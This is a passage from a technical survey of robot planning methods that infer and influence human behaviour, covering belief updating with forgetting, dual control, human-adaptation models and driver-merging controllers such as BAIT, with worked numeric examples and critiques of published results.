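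If the driver then begins to contest, each acceleration divides the odds by 16, so the odds return to even only after ten accelerations. Merging carries a penalty of 20 if the driver contests and none if the driver yields, while waiting carries a penalty of 6, so waiting is better once the probability of contesting exceeds 30%. The car would therefore merge in front of a contesting driver ten times before it first waited.

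One remedy is a forgetting factor λ, a number between 0 and 1. Before each update, the controller raises every old probability to the power λ, which flattens the belief, and then applies Bayes' rule. Evidence from n encounters ago keeps λⁿ of its weight. Another remedy is a small reset probability. Before each update, the controller allows for a chance of, say, 2% that the driver's type has changed, and mixes that share of its starting belief into the current one.

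The table gives the probability of "contests" after ten encounters in which the driver braked, followed by some in which the driver accelerated.

| Accelerations | Bayes' rule alone | Forgetting factor of 0.8 | Reset probability of 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | almost 0 | 0.08% | 15% |
| 2 | almost 0 | 5% | 74% |
| 3 | almost 0 | 61% | 98% |
| 10 | 50% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

With forgetting, the car starts to wait after three accelerations, and with resets after two.

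Both remedies have drawbacks. With resets, a single uncharacteristic acceleration from a reliable driver raises the probability of "contests" to 15%. Forgetting makes it hard to separate similar models. If one model gives an 80% chance of yielding and another gives 70%, and the driver yields every time, the odds between them never reach two to one with a forgetting factor of 0.8. Forgetting also cannot raise a model's probability from exactly zero, whereas a reset can.

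*Active Uncertainty Reduction for Human-Robot Interaction* (Hu and Fisac, 2022) uses a more general form of reset. After each observation, a transition model spreads the probability to account for possible changes in the person's condition, such as from attentive to distracted. Changes that follow a pattern require a model with more structure, such as a two-layer particle filter that tracks both the person's strategy and the rule by which it changes.

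### Estimating how far ahead a person reasons

*Adaptive Shared Control with Online Bounded-Rational Human Behavior Estimation* (Ascencio Trejo, Pieters and Alcan, 2026) includes a forgetting factor in an estimator for shared control, where a person and a robot operate the same machine at once. Its family of models applies level-k reasoning to the person and the robot, with five levels that start from a person who ignores the robot's help. The computer calculates each level's policy, and the robot's best response to it, before the interaction begins.

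During the interaction, the estimator divides time into short intervals of 0.06 or 0.1 seconds. For each level j, it simulates how the machine would have moved if a person at that level had been acting together with the robot. The residual ρ_j is the gap between the simulated and the measured movement, added up over the interval. The estimator then computes

new R_j = λ R_j + ρ_j

and makes the probability of level j proportional to exp(−β R_j), where β sets how sharply it favours the best-fitting level. This is Bayes' rule with forgetting, with exp(−β ρ_j) as the likelihood. The robot needs to measure only the movement of the machine, not the force the person applies.

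In simulation, the estimates moved towards the true mixture of levels. Ascencio Trejo and colleagues measured the mismatch with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions agree. On a standard nonlinear test system, it fell from 0.43–0.47 to 0.002–0.042 in eight seconds. The fit was worse on a two-joint arm. One simulated person acted at level 3 with probability 0.83, but after a minute the estimate for that level was 0.36, still the highest of the five.

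Both tests used λ = 1, which keeps all past evidence at full weight, so they did not test forgetting. The good match on the first system may also be partly due to the set-up. The simulated person drew a new level at random in every interval, and a rule without forgetting would normally end up assigning nearly all the probability to one level. That didn't happen here, probably because the task finished first. Once the machine is at rest on its target, every level predicts the same thing and the residuals stop growing. The true mixtures also came from a similar exponential formula.

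The robot then chooses the action with the lowest expected cost over all five levels, looking one interval ahead. On the first system, the resulting cost was 40.1% lower than when the robot replied to the most likely level, and 27.5% lower than when it averaged the stored replies to all the levels. Part of the reduction came from the robot doing far less work, while the simulated person did slightly more than under either alternative. Because the cost is quadratic, the best action depends only on the average of the predicted human inputs. Using this average saves computing time, but it has the same weakness as merging the forecasts for a pedestrian who may go left or right.

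### How soon the robot can know

To set the branching time of a scenario tree, a designer has to predict when the robot will know the person's response. Bajcsy, Siththaranjan and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Human Models that Adapt Online*, calculate this time instead of guessing it. Their idea is to treat the learning rule itself as a dynamical system. The state consists of the person's position and the robot's current estimate, and the input is whatever the person does next:

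new estimate = f_L(estimate, person's state, person's action)

This has the same form as the equation for a vehicle's motion, with the estimate in place of the vehicle's position and the person's actions in place of the steering. Engineers use reachability analysis to find every state a vehicle could reach and the shortest time it could take to get there. The same methods can find every estimate a robot could reach under a learning rule. They also give the shortest time to a confident, correct estimate, if the person acts as revealingly as possible, and the longest, if the person acts as misleadingly as possible.

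The longest learning time would be infinite if the person could do anything, so Bajcsy and colleagues restrict the person to actions that are reasonably likely given their real goal. In their main example, an autonomous car turns left across the path of an oncoming driver, who may go straight or turn left. The driver has three steering options at each step and can use only those with a probability of at least 0.27. The car has to be 90% sure of the driver's goal. The planner uses the longest learning time over both goals as its branching time.

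They compared this with a planner that guards against both goals throughout, and with one that branches after 0.33 seconds, a time chosen by rule of thumb. The table gives the average distance the car still had to cover at the end and the average smallest gap between the cars. A negative gap means a collision.

| Branching time | Starting belief | Distance left | Smallest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | not used | 6.88 m | 0.73 m |
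| 0.33 seconds | favours the true goal | 5.13 m | 0.19 m |
| 0.33 seconds | even | 6.10 m | −0.76 m |
| 0.33 seconds | favours the wrong goal | 5.13 m | −1.55 m |
| Longest learning time | favours the true goal | 2.33 m | 0.58 m |
| Longest learning time | even | 3.42 m | 0.55 m |
| Longest learning time | favours the wrong goal | 5.25 m | 0.54 m |

Branching too early was dangerous unless the car's first guess was right. With the calculated time, a wrong first guess reduced the car's progress but hardly changed the gap. The gaps varied between runs with a standard deviation of about 0.8 metres, so these averages do not establish that every run avoided a collision. The calculated time also stops being a limit if the driver steers in ways that are unlikely under the model.

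Bajcsy and colleagues also asked how quickly a robot could notice that its model of a person was wrong. In their simulation, the robot assumed that a pedestrian in a bookshop was walking to the door. Even if the pedestrian did everything possible to reveal a different intention, the robot needed 0.9 to 2.7 seconds (two to six observations) to notice, depending on where the pedestrian started. A pedestrian who starts near the door can quickly reveal the error by walking away from it, but in a cramped corner the only free paths are the same whether the pedestrian is heading to the door or elsewhere. Detection also took longer when the robot began with more confidence in its model.

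The starting estimate also matters for other learning rules. In another example, the robot estimated a weight between 0 and 1 for how much a person cares about avoiding obstacles. It needed at least 4.7 seconds to learn that the real value was 0.1 when it started from 0.9, but it could reach any other value in under 2.2 seconds when it started from 0.25. The person had to walk around obstacles to get anywhere, so even someone in a hurry looked cautious at first. A designer would not easily have guessed that 0.25 was the better starting value. But the calculation requires a lot of computation as the number of unknowns grows, and these examples had only one or two possible goals or a single weight.

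### Making a learning rule more stable

The robot in the obstacle example keeps a single best guess, θ, and adjusts it slightly after each observation. This is faster than maintaining a probability for every possibility, but one clumsy action by the person can move the guess in the wrong direction. *StROL* (Mehta, Meng et al., 2023) redesigns the learning rule so that it tolerates more of these mistakes.

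Their starting point is the usual update

new θ = θ + α g

where g depends on what the person just did and α is the learning rate. If θ* is what the person really wants and e = θ* − θ is the current error, an update brings the guess closer exactly when

α² |g|² − 2α (e · g) < 0

If a single preference has a true value of 1 and the current guess is 0, the condition requires the step α g to lie between 0 and 2. The guess may overshoot, but by no more than the original error. Someone who shoves a robot arm too hard might cause a step of 2.5, which leaves the guess further from 1 than it was at 0. Their next correction may overshoot in the other direction, and the arm can swing between two behaviours without settling.

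StROL uses a neural network to compute a correction, which it adds to g. The designer supplies a prior, which describes the preferences people are likely to have, and a model of how people err when conveying them. The computer uses these to simulate many people, then adjusts the network to make the left-hand side of the condition, summed over all of them, as negative as possible. Mehta and colleagues call the range of actions that satisfy the condition a basin of attraction. In an example with a cup and a laptop, the robot using the original rule could draw opposite conclusions from two nearly identical pushes. With the correction, it interpreted one broad range of pushes as "keep away from the laptop" and another as "ignore it".

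A network trained on the sum can do very well for some simulated people and still violate the condition for others, so StROL improves stability without guaranteeing it. In one study, 12 people pushed a robot arm to teach it how to carry a cup. The robot learned more accurately with StROL than with two existing methods, and people spent less time correcting it. One of the three tasks involved preferences outside the prior, but the main results are averages over all three.

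In simulations, StROL was clearly better than the ordinary update when people made the kinds of mistakes that the network had trained on, but no better when their preferences came from a different prior. Mehta and colleagues limit the correction to the size of g because an unlimited correction could pull every guess towards an expected preference and prevent people from teaching the robot anything else. The designer faces the same trade-off as with forgetting factors, because a robot that treats odd behaviour as a slip will also be slow to learn that a person really is unusual.

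### Actions that also gather information

All of these methods observe the person's behaviour without acting to learn more about it. But a car that stays well behind a gap learns little about whether the driver would have let it in. Dual control is the branch of control theory that studies actions that both serve the task and change how much the controller will know later. The name comes from work by A. A. Feldbaum in 1960. Under the definition Hu and Fisac use, an action has a dual effect if it can change the spread of the belief about a hidden quantity. Almost any action near another driver meets this definition, so the practical question is how far to compromise the task to gain information.

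In the merging example, edging over to the lane line cost 1 and revealed the driver's response with certainty. Suppose the car can observe only whether the driver accelerates, with the likelihoods of 0.05, 0.3 and 0.8 from the start of this section. Under the first belief, the driver accelerates with probability 0.175. If the driver accelerates, the car waits, at a cost of 6. Otherwise it merges, at an average cost of 1.16. Weighted by probability, these costs average 2.01, and edging over adds 1, for a total of 3.01.

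| Belief | Merge now | Wait | Edge over, certain evidence | Edge over, uncertain evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 2.8 | 6 | 2.4 | 3.01 |
| 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 | 9.2 | 6 | 4.6 | 5.99 |

When the evidence is uncertain, the car should merge at once in the first case, and in the second it gains almost nothing by edging over. Probing is worthwhile only if the result is likely to change what the robot does next and the robot can interpret it reliably.

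A controller can make this calculation for itself if its plan includes its own future beliefs. Write V(x, b) for the lowest expected cost from state x with belief b. Then

V(x, b) = minimum over the robot's actions of [immediate cost + expected V(x′, b′)]

where x′ and b′ are the next state and the next belief. Since b′ depends on the action, the value of information is already part of the expected cost. Hu and Fisac call this implicit dual control. In explicit dual control, the designer adds a separate bonus for reducing uncertainty, as Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues did for cars in 2018. The bonus is easier to compute, but someone has to choose its size. In the first row of the table, any bonus worth more than 0.21 would make the car edge over when it ought to merge.

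Solving the equation exactly is out of reach for all but the simplest problems, because there are infinitely many possible beliefs. Hu and Fisac approximate it in three steps:

1. They describe a driver as a blend of a focused driver, who makes room, and a distracted one, who doesn't, with an unknown preference for the left or right lane. They replace each of these noisy-rational models with a bell curve centred on the driver's best action, which turns the belief update into a short formula.
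2. They build a scenario tree from a few sampled drivers. At each node of the first few steps, the formula computes what the car would believe by then, given its planned actions. If the optimiser changes an action, the later beliefs and the probabilities of the branches change as well.
3. After those steps, they extend each branch without further branching, as Qi and colleagues do, and without counting on new observations.

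In one simulated run, the car approached a human-driven car along the middle of the road, where the driver would react to it whichever lane they preferred. The car soon had a good estimate of that preference. When the preference switched after six seconds, the car swerved in time, while all three planners without dual control caused a collision. In another run, the car overtook in six seconds. One of the other planners stayed behind for the full ten seconds because it never learned that the driver was willing to make room.

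Over repeated trials, the implicit method balanced cost and safety better than all four alternatives. One of these, which used an explicit information bonus, also had few collisions but a higher cost. The results are meaningful only as a comparison, since the implicit method still had a collision rate of up to 15% at its least cautious setting. The simulated drivers also came from the same game-theoretic method that the planner used for its predictions. The car needed a new plan every 0.2 seconds, but each plan took 0.48 seconds, compared with 0.18 for a similar tree without dual control. With three people nearby, planning took 4 seconds.

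### Critical decision points

A robot can also look for situations in which people with different goals would act differently. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026), in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, call these critical decision points. For each goal, their robot has a bank of policies, meaning various ways in which someone might pursue it, and averages them into one distribution over the person's next action. The measure of a state s, given the history H, is

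M(s, H) = Σ D(π_i, π_j)

where π_i is the average policy for goal i, D measures how far two distributions differ, and the sum covers every pair of goals. A state is a critical decision point if M exceeds a chosen threshold.

On the ramp, D could be the difference between two drivers' probabilities of accelerating. If three drivers have probabilities of 0.05, 0.3 and 0.8, the differences are 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, so M is 1.5. If the car is so far away that every driver keeps going, M is close to 0. The robot plans several steps ahead and favours actions that both advance the task and lead the person towards a state where M is high.

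The basic measure does not depend on the robot's current belief, so the robot can compute it in advance for a whole map. But a state can then score highly because it separates two goals that the robot has already ruled out. For tasks in which the order of events matters, Ghose and colleagues instead compare the belief based on past actions with the belief that possible future actions would produce.

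They tested this version on cooking, where a person and a robot take turns to prepare one of 30 dishes and only the person knows which. Many dishes begin with the same steps, so the robot prefers actions that suit most of the dishes still possible, such as fetching a spoon. These actions are unlikely to do harm, and they use up the uninformative steps, so the person soon has to do something specific, such as adding kale to either the pan or the bowl.

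| Method, in simulation | Extra steps per dish |
|---|---|
| Critical decision points, using the history | 0.70 |
| Maximising information gain | 7.02 |
| Critical decision points, ignoring the history | 9.46 |
| Updating beliefs without seeking information | 11.0 |

A dish takes 18.7 steps on average if the robot makes no mistakes. The robot usually stopped guessing the wrong dish by about halfway through the task. The robot that maximised information gain often committed to a specific dish too early and fetched ingredients nobody needed. Leaving out either half of the new method's score also made the method worse. A robot that only chose general actions guessed the dish fairly well but wasted steps, and one that only sought information guessed badly.

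In the second test, a game of hide-and-seek, the robot had to catch a hider with a secret route. Whenever the hider saw the robot, it fled and later returned to its route, so chasing it mostly revealed how it fled. The robot showed itself just long enough to drive the hider towards a critical decision point, then moved out of sight and watched which way the hider went. It caught the hider sooner than two simpler strategies in all four simulated buildings. With real robots, it took 27 time steps on average, while searching at random took 39 more steps and chasing the hider took 24 more.

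These good results apply to people whose behavior the robot's policy bank covers. The simulated cooks followed the same recipe structures that generated the training data for the robot's predictions. In the trials with real robots, one of the researchers played the cook or steered the hider along a route from the bank. The method also assumes that the person keeps the same goal throughout. A hider who understood the tactic could exploit it, for example by zigzagging, which Bajcsy and colleagues found keeps an observer uncertain longest.

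### When probing does not pay

Probing works only if the person's reaction to the robot is part of what the robot needs to learn. *Safe and Efficient Exploration of Human Models During Human-Robot Interaction* (Pandya and Liu, 2022) tested this in simulation with a person who walks towards a goal and keeps away from the robot. In some runs, the robot did not know how the person moved in general; in others, it did not know how the person reacted to it; and in a third group, it knew neither.

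The study compared three ways for the robot to move. A "risk-seeking" robot went where its predictions were least certain, a "risk-averse" one went where they were most certain, and a "risk-neutral" one headed for its own goal. All three updated their models as they went. A safety controller could override any action that might bring the robot too close to the person, allowing for three standard deviations of error in the predictions.

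All three robots learned equally well when they were uncertain only about how the person moved in general. The person would have walked in much the same way wherever the robot was, so exploring did not produce better data. When the robots were uncertain about how the person would react to them, the risk-seeking robot ended up with the best model.

The risk-averse robot's predictions soon became accurate because it had moved so far away that the person no longer reacted to it. But when Pandya and Liu tested its model in new encounters, the model did worse than those of the other robots. Similarly, a merging car that always waits may predict drivers almost perfectly for months without learning what any of them would do if it moved over.

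Exploring also caused the robot's safety controller to intervene. The table gives the average number of interventions in 100 steps.

| What the robot did not know | Risk-seeking | Risk-neutral | Risk-averse |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the person moves in general | 4.6 | 5.2 | 4.6 |
| How the person reacts to the robot | 19.7 | 6.3 | 0.9 |
| Both | 13.2 | 7.0 | 4.5 |

The safety controller made the robot's final model worse because each intervention kept the robot away from the person, and it would have learned the most up close. The effect disappeared when Pandya and Liu made the person react more strongly. The robot could then observe reactions from outside the minimum distance. This suggests that a robot can safely test the responses of people who react early, such as a driver who slows down when another car signals. It would need another way to learn about a driver who reacts only at the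 last moment.

The experiments used ten starting arrangements and a simulated person who reacted to the robot in the same way throughout. Real people may learn from being probed. A driver who has seen the same car edge towards the line and retreat several times may conclude that it can be bluffed, so the car's probing may teach the driver to contest its moves. Hu and Fisac leave this effect of the robot's decisions on the person's hidden state to later work.

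## Modelling how the person changes

A reset probability lets a driver's type change, but it makes the change equally likely whatever the car does. The controller can detect afterwards that a driver has stopped yielding, but its plans do not account for the possibility that merging caused this.

Better estimates do not solve this problem. Suppose the driver's probability of yielding, p, again starts at 0.95 and falls by 0.05 with each merge, but now also recovers by 0.05, up to 0.95, each time the car waits. Merging is still worth 13p − 10 on average, and waiting is worth 0. One car knows the exact value of p before every encounter but plans as if its own actions had no effect on p. It merges four times, bringing p down to 0.75, and then alternates between waiting and merging, gaining 0.40 from each merge at p = 0.80. After 20 encounters it has gained 8.7. A car that alternates from the beginning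 makes every merge at p = 0.95 and gains 23.5. To find that plan, a controller needs a model of how merging and waiting change the driver.

### A person who may switch to the robot's way

Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa (2017), in *Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks*, built such a model for a person and a robot carrying a table out of a room together. The robot can face the door or face away from it. The task goes better if the robot faces the door, because its sensor points forwards, but the person may prefer the opposite. Nikolaidis and colleagues call each way of doing the task a mode. While the two partners follow different modes, they turn the table in opposite directions and it does not move.

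After each disagreement, the person switches to the robot's mode with probability α and otherwise keeps their own. The robot does not know α, which differs between people, so it assigns a probability to each of five possible values: 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. If all five are equally likely at first, one refusal changes their probabilities to 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, which lowers the average estimate of α from 0.5 to 0.25. A second refusal lowers it to about 0.17. If the person switches at the first disagreement instead, the estimate rises to 0.75. The robot therefore insists on facing the door at first, and gives in once it is fairly sure that the person will not adapt.

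Nikolaidis and colleagues model this as a mixed-observability Markov decision process (MOMDP), a planning problem in which the robot can see part of the state and has to infer the rest. The robot can see the table's angle and both partners' recent modes, which together have 734 combinations. Only α is hidden. The full problem has 5 × 734 = 3,670 states, but the robot's belief consists of five numbers.

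The model also needs a value for k, the number of past steps a person takes into account. In a pilot study with 30 people, setting k to 1 caused problems in 23% of cases. The person and robot would switch modes at the same moment. When the person then went back to their original mode, which the robot had just used, the robot wrongly concluded that the person was adapting. With k = 3, the robot considers the mode each partner used most often in the last three steps, and correctly treats the same move as a refusal to adapt. A larger k makes the robot slower to respond to a real change, and the number of states grows exponentially with k.

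In this model, the robot changes the person's mode but α stays the same, so the model cannot represent a driver who gives way ten times and then loses patience.

### A person who learns about the robot

Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*, describe a more gradual change. Someone who steers a robot arm for the first time has wrong ideas about how it moves, and corrects them by watching what it does. Write θ for what the person currently believes, for example about how far the arm drifts to one side. Learning then takes the form of a dynamical system:

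next θ = f_L(starting θ, all states and actions so far)

Bajcsy and colleagues wrote a robot's learning rule in a similar form. Here the person is the learner, and their learning rule, f_L, is unknown, so Tian and colleagues represent it as a neural network and estimate it from recordings of 12 people learning to steer the arm. Because the recordings don't show what people believed, the computer uses a trial version of f_L to work out what each person would have believed at every moment, and calculates how probable their recorded actions were under the noisy-rational model. It then adjusts f_L to make those actions more probable.

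Every change in θ changes the best way to steer, so computing it exactly would mean solving a new control problem at each time step. Tian and colleagues avoid this by treating the arm's motion as linear and the person's reward as quadratic, so that a standard formula gives the best action directly.

The robot plans with θ as part of the state, so it can choose movements for what they will teach the person. Suppose the arm drifts by 0.15 at each movement, and the person starts with an estimate of 0 and corrects a fifth of the remaining error each time. After three movements the estimate is 0.07. If the robot doubles the visible drift for those three movements, the estimate reaches 0.146, almost the true value. In the user study, the teaching robot exaggerated the drift at first. A robot that takes θ as fixed has no reason to do this, because it would expect the exaggeration only to make the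 steering worse.

Unlike the table-carrying robot, this one plans with a single estimate of θ and assigns no probabilities to alternatives. It also assumes that everyone learns by the same rule and acts as if the robot were contributing nothing. The second assumption is reasonable for a beginner who thinks they are steering alone, but less so for a driver who suspects that a car is trying to cut in.

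### Two speeds of change

Sagheb and colleagues combine a hidden trait that the robot must infer with a rule for how the robot's actions change it. They begin by acknowledging that a person's next action may depend on the entire history of states and actions. No controller could learn a function of the whole history from a few dozen encounters, so they compress the history into two hidden variables:

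a_H = π_H(s, z)

next z = g_s(s, a_R, a_H, z, φ)

next φ = g_l(s, a_R, a_H, φ)

The first equation is the robot's model of the person's policy. It predicts the action a_H from the physical state s and the fast variable z, which stands for the person's current strategy, such as driving defensively. If z is known, the history does not change the prediction.

The function g_s describes the fast dynamics, or how the person's strategy changes in response to what has just happened. It depends on the slow variable φ, which might be a rule such as "slow down if the car merges, speed up otherwise". The function g_l describes the slow dynamics, or how the rule itself changes. A driver may follow that rule for weeks and then, after enough merges, replace it with "speed up if the car merges".

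Sagheb and colleagues then join the physical state and the two hidden variables into an augmented state x = (s, z, φ). Replacing a_H with the robot's prediction gives:

next s = f(s, a_R, π_H(s, z))

next z = g_s(s, a_R, π_H(s, z), z, φ)

next φ = g_l(s, a_R, π_H(s, z), φ)

The only input left is a_R, the robot's own action, so the system is underactuated. A single acceleration by the car moves it and also affects the driver's mood and how the driver will treat the car in future. The robot's reward still depends only on s, so a driver's irritation lowers the reward only if it later leads to worse positions on the road.

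### Three merges

These equations imply a delay, because the car's action in one encounter changes φ for the next encounter, and φ then helps to determine z for the encounter after that. In the following invented sequence, a merge makes a "wary" driver defensive and a "fed-up" driver aggressive. The first merge happens to turn the driver from wary to fed up.

| Encounter | Car | Rule φ | Strategy z | Driver's action |
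|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | merges | wary | defensive | brakes |
| 2 | merges | fed up | defensive | brakes |
| 3 | merges | fed up | aggressive | accelerates |

The driver brakes in the second encounter exactly as in the first, although the rule has already changed. So a planner that looks only one encounter ahead cannot predict the later negative effects of the first merge.

The car cannot observe φ or z. Suppose the driver starts out wary and defensive, each merge makes a wary driver fed up with probability 0.2, and the car's model includes both facts. After two merges, the car assigns a probability of 0.36 to the driver being fed up. It predicts aggressive behaviour in the third encounter with probability only 0.2, because only the first merge can have affected the driver's behaviour by then. A third merge therefore has an expected value of 13 × 0.8 − 10 = 0.4, compared with 3 for each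 of the first two.

If the driver brakes again in the third encounter, the car learns that the first merge did not make the driver fed up, but it learns nothing about the second. The probability that the driver is already fed up falls to 0.2. The third merge then raises it back to 0.36, so the car remains somewhat uncertain even about a driver who has braked every time.

Sagheb and colleagues illustrate their framework with a longer version of this story. The car merges, the driver slows down, and the car infers that the driver is defensive. The driver's rules change over many encounters. Later, the car stays in its own lane because it predicts the driver would now change lanes to get around it.

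### The planning problem

Sagheb and colleagues' MOMDP consists of the augmented states, the robot's actions, the three equations for the next state, the robot's observations, its reward and a horizon. At each step the robot observes the current physical state and the person's previous action. It uses π_H to judge which values of z make that action likely, and g_s to judge which values of φ make those changes in z likely. This gives the robot a joint belief over z and φ.

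The planning horizon can span many encounters. With N encounters of T steps each, the planner adds up reward over N × T steps, so it can choose a merge that keeps the driver cooperative for a month over one that gives more reward today.

An exact solution would have to consider every belief the robot might form. For their driving tests, Sagheb and colleagues used an approximate solver, POMCPOW, which samples possible drivers from the belief and simulates the results of different actions. They acknowledge that such solvers become impractical as the states and actions gain dimensions. Each additional person makes this worse by adding a separate z and φ. With two possible strategies and two possible rules per driver, there are four hidden combinations for one driver and 64 for three.

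The solution is optimal only if g_s and g_l are correct. If g_l is wrong, the planner may hold back for months to preserve drivers' goodwill, even though the actions it avoids would not have bothered them.

### Leader-follower planning as a special case

Sagheb and colleagues call their framework unified because they can derive earlier methods from it by adding assumptions. To reach the leader-follower model, they first change what the person can see. The framework normally lets people observe only the robot's past actions, but here the person also sees its next H actions. The fast variable is then simply the robot's plan:

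next z = A_R

They also remove φ. The robot knows its own plan, so nothing in the augmented state is hidden, and the MOMDP becomes an ordinary Markov decision process. If π_H gives the person's best reply to z, this is the leader-follower problem.

The derivation shows exactly what a leader-follower planner assumes, which is that the driver knows the car's plan and that only the physical state carries over to the next encounter. However, the derivation is weak evidence for the framework, because the variable z can stand for anything, even another agent's complete plan, so the framework can fit almost any model of a person.

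### Learned-strategy planning as a special case

The other derivation covers methods such as RILI, which learn a person's strategy from earlier encounters. Sagheb and colleagues set

next φ = φ

so that the person's rule never changes. They then apply an approximation from 1995 known as QMDP, in which the robot plans as if it will see the complete state, including z and φ, at the next step. This splits the problem in two. The robot estimates the hidden variables, then plans as if the estimate were correct.

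QMDP assumes that the answer will arrive anyway, so the robot has no reason to incur a cost to gain information, as in a scenario tree built on the same assumption. In the merging example, merging at once had an expected cost of 2.8 and edging over 2.4. A third option, holding back for a moment, costs 0.5 and reveals nothing. QMDP values it at 0.5 + 1.4 = 1.9 and selects it. A moment later the car has learned nothing, so it makes the same calculation and holds back again.

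That version of QMDP still averages over the belief to choose the current action. The methods that Sagheb and colleagues cover use a single best guess instead. In the example, the best guess is that the driver will yield, so the car merges at once. The car does not edge over under either approach.

RILI can still detect that someone has changed, because it re-estimates φ from the last four encounters. In this account, however, it has no rule connecting its own actions to the change. It is therefore in the same position as the car that always had the correct value of p and earned 8.7.

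*Planning Persuasive Trajectories Based on a Leader-Follower Game Model* lies between these cases. In it, a car predicts that a driver will infer the car's role, leader or follower, from its movements and then tend to take the other role. The predicted driver can switch roles only once per plan. Each new plan assumes that the driver initially considers both roles equally likely for the car, so the prediction does not account for what the driver may have learned from earlier merges.

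### Keeping the person uncertain

When the full problem is too hard to solve, Sagheb and colleagues suggest a one-step approximation. They let z be the person's reward, and φ the person's estimate of the robot's reward. The robot assumes that it will see the hidden variables two steps from now, one step later than under QMDP. It therefore has to consider how its next action will change φ. The new reward is

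λ H(next φ) + Σ r_R(s)

where the sum is the ordinary task reward, H is the Shannon entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and λ sets its weight. The robot earns a bonus for leaving the person unsure of what it wants. Dual control, by contrast, gives a robot reason to reduce its own uncertainty about the person.

Calculating the bonus requires a model of how people draw conclusions from what the robot does. In *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, where this method first appeared, the person multiplies the probability of each possible robot reward by the exponential of what the robot's behaviour would have earned under it. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that a drone does or does not mind collisions (an entropy of 1 bit). If the drone backs off, which scores 2 points more if it minds, the person's probability that it minds rises to 88% and the entropy falls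 to 0.53 bits. Backing off again would raise the probability to 98% and lower the entropy to 0.13 bits. Crossing boldly instead, which scores 2 points less if the drone minds, would return the probability to 50% and the entropy to 1 bit. With λ at 1, the drone therefore crosses boldly unless doing so loses more than 0.87 in task reward.

The drone in Sagheb and colleagues' experiment behaved much like this. It switched between giving way only when the person was very close and giving way from further off.

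The 2022 paper also proposed two simpler ways to make the robot unpredictable. One adds random noise to the robot's actions, within limits meant to prevent collisions. The other rewards the robot for following paths unlike its earlier ones. Neither needs a model of what the person believes, but a person can find the path surprising and still be quite sure that the drone will stop.

The entropy bonus assumes that the robot always benefits from the person's uncertainty, whereas a full solution would work out when it does. A driver who cannot tell whether a car will brake may leave it more room, but may also brake hard in the middle of a junction. The 2022 paper had already presented the method, with nearly the same formula, as a modification of the leader-follower game before the 2025 paper derived it again from the MOMDP. Any success the method has is therefore more direct evidence for the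 idea of staying unpredictable than for the general equations.

### A faster controller that also counts trust

In *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)*, Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026), several of whom also worked on the 2025 framework, keep its two speeds of change but replace its solver. They object that the solver is too slow and that unpredictable robots lose people's trust.

In BAIT, z describes how much weight the driver currently gives to making progress and to avoiding a collision. The slow variable φ describes how the driver expects the car to behave, from 0 (it will push in) to 1 (it will give way). A driver who expects the car to give way shifts weight towards making progress, and one who expects it to push in shifts weight towards avoiding a collision.

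BAIT estimates both with a particle filter, which represents a belief by a set of guesses, or particles, each with a weight. The filter has two layers. The upper layer holds 20 guesses about φ, and each of these has 50 guesses about z of its own. One step of the filter works as follows:

1. Each guess about φ drifts slightly at random. With a probability of 2%, the filter replaces it with a completely new one.
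2. Each guess about z moves halfway towards the strategy that fits its φ, plus some noise.
3. The filter gives more weight to values of z that explain the driver's last five actions, with the most recent counting most.
4. It gives more weight to values of φ whose guesses about z did well, and to values that fit the recent movements of the two cars.

The last step uses the gap and the closing speed as evidence about φ, because a driver's actions reveal φ only indirectly, through z. If the car has just merged assertively, the filter counts this as evidence that the driver no longer expects the car to give way. It uses this evidence only when the car is ahead and within 25 metres. But these measurements mainly show what the car did, so the method relies on an assumption about what the driver concluded from it, and a driver who was looking in the mirror may have concluded nothing.

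With these settings, φ also changes fairly quickly. The filter updates once a second, so a reading of the cars' movements keeps only about 6% of its original weight after ten seconds, while encounters last 75 seconds. Much of BAIT's estimate of the driver's long-term view may therefore come from the current encounter.

### One averaged forecast

To plan, BAIT generates 100 possible action sequences, each five steps long, and combines them, giving more weight to those that better meet its objective. Running all 1,000 pairs of guesses through every sequence would take 500,000 predictions of the driver's next move. BAIT instead averages the guesses into one φ and one z and predicts a single driver without random variation, which takes 500 predictions. In simulation, the controller needed about 0.11 seconds per step.

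The average can describe a driver who matches none of the possibilities, as when a planner merges the forecasts for a pedestrian who may go left or right. Here it also confuses the robot's uncertainty about the driver with the driver's uncertainty about the robot. Suppose the filter gives equal probability to the driver being 10% or 90% sure that the car will give way. The average is 50%, so the planner treats the driver as completely unsure, with an entropy of 1 bit, although the entropy is only 0.47 bits in either case. A controller designed to make the driver uncertain will then wrongly treat that goal as met. The single forecast also leaves out what the robot will learn along the way, so BAIT does not count the information from probing as a benefit.

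The planner scores the forecast with a weighted sum:

β C_infl + (1 − β) C_trust

The two costs are

C_infl = 0.8 (1 − H)² + 0.2 φ²

C_trust = 0.9 H² + 0.1 (1 − φ)²

where H is the entropy of φ in bits. At β = 1 the car pursues only influence, and at β = 0 only trust.

| Driver's probability that the car gives way | C_infl | C_trust |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.93 |
| 0.9 | 0.39 | 0.20 |

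The influence cost is lowest when the driver cannot tell what the car will do. The trust cost, C_trust, is lowest when the driver is confident that the car will give way, but it mostly measures predictability. It is 0.28 for a car that reliably pushes in and 0.20 for one that reliably gives way, although most drivers would trust the second car much more.

The version of BAIT that adapts to the driver sets β to either 0 or 1. It switches to influence if fewer than 60% of its last five merges succeeded, or if φ rises above 0.7, and returns to trust when neither condition holds. Because of the success count, the controller's choice depends partly on earlier encounters.

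BAIT handles safety and the merge itself outside this trade-off, by rejecting any action sequence whose average task cost plus one standard deviation exceeds a limit. Mun and colleagues call this a CVaR constraint. For costs that follow a bell curve, it is equivalent to limiting the average cost of the worst 38% of outcomes, which is fairly mild caution.

### What designers still supply

A robot that uses Sagheb and colleagues' framework can revise its estimates of z and φ, but someone has to specify the possible values of φ and how φ changes from one to another.

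| Method | What can change | Where the rule for change comes from |
|---|---|---|
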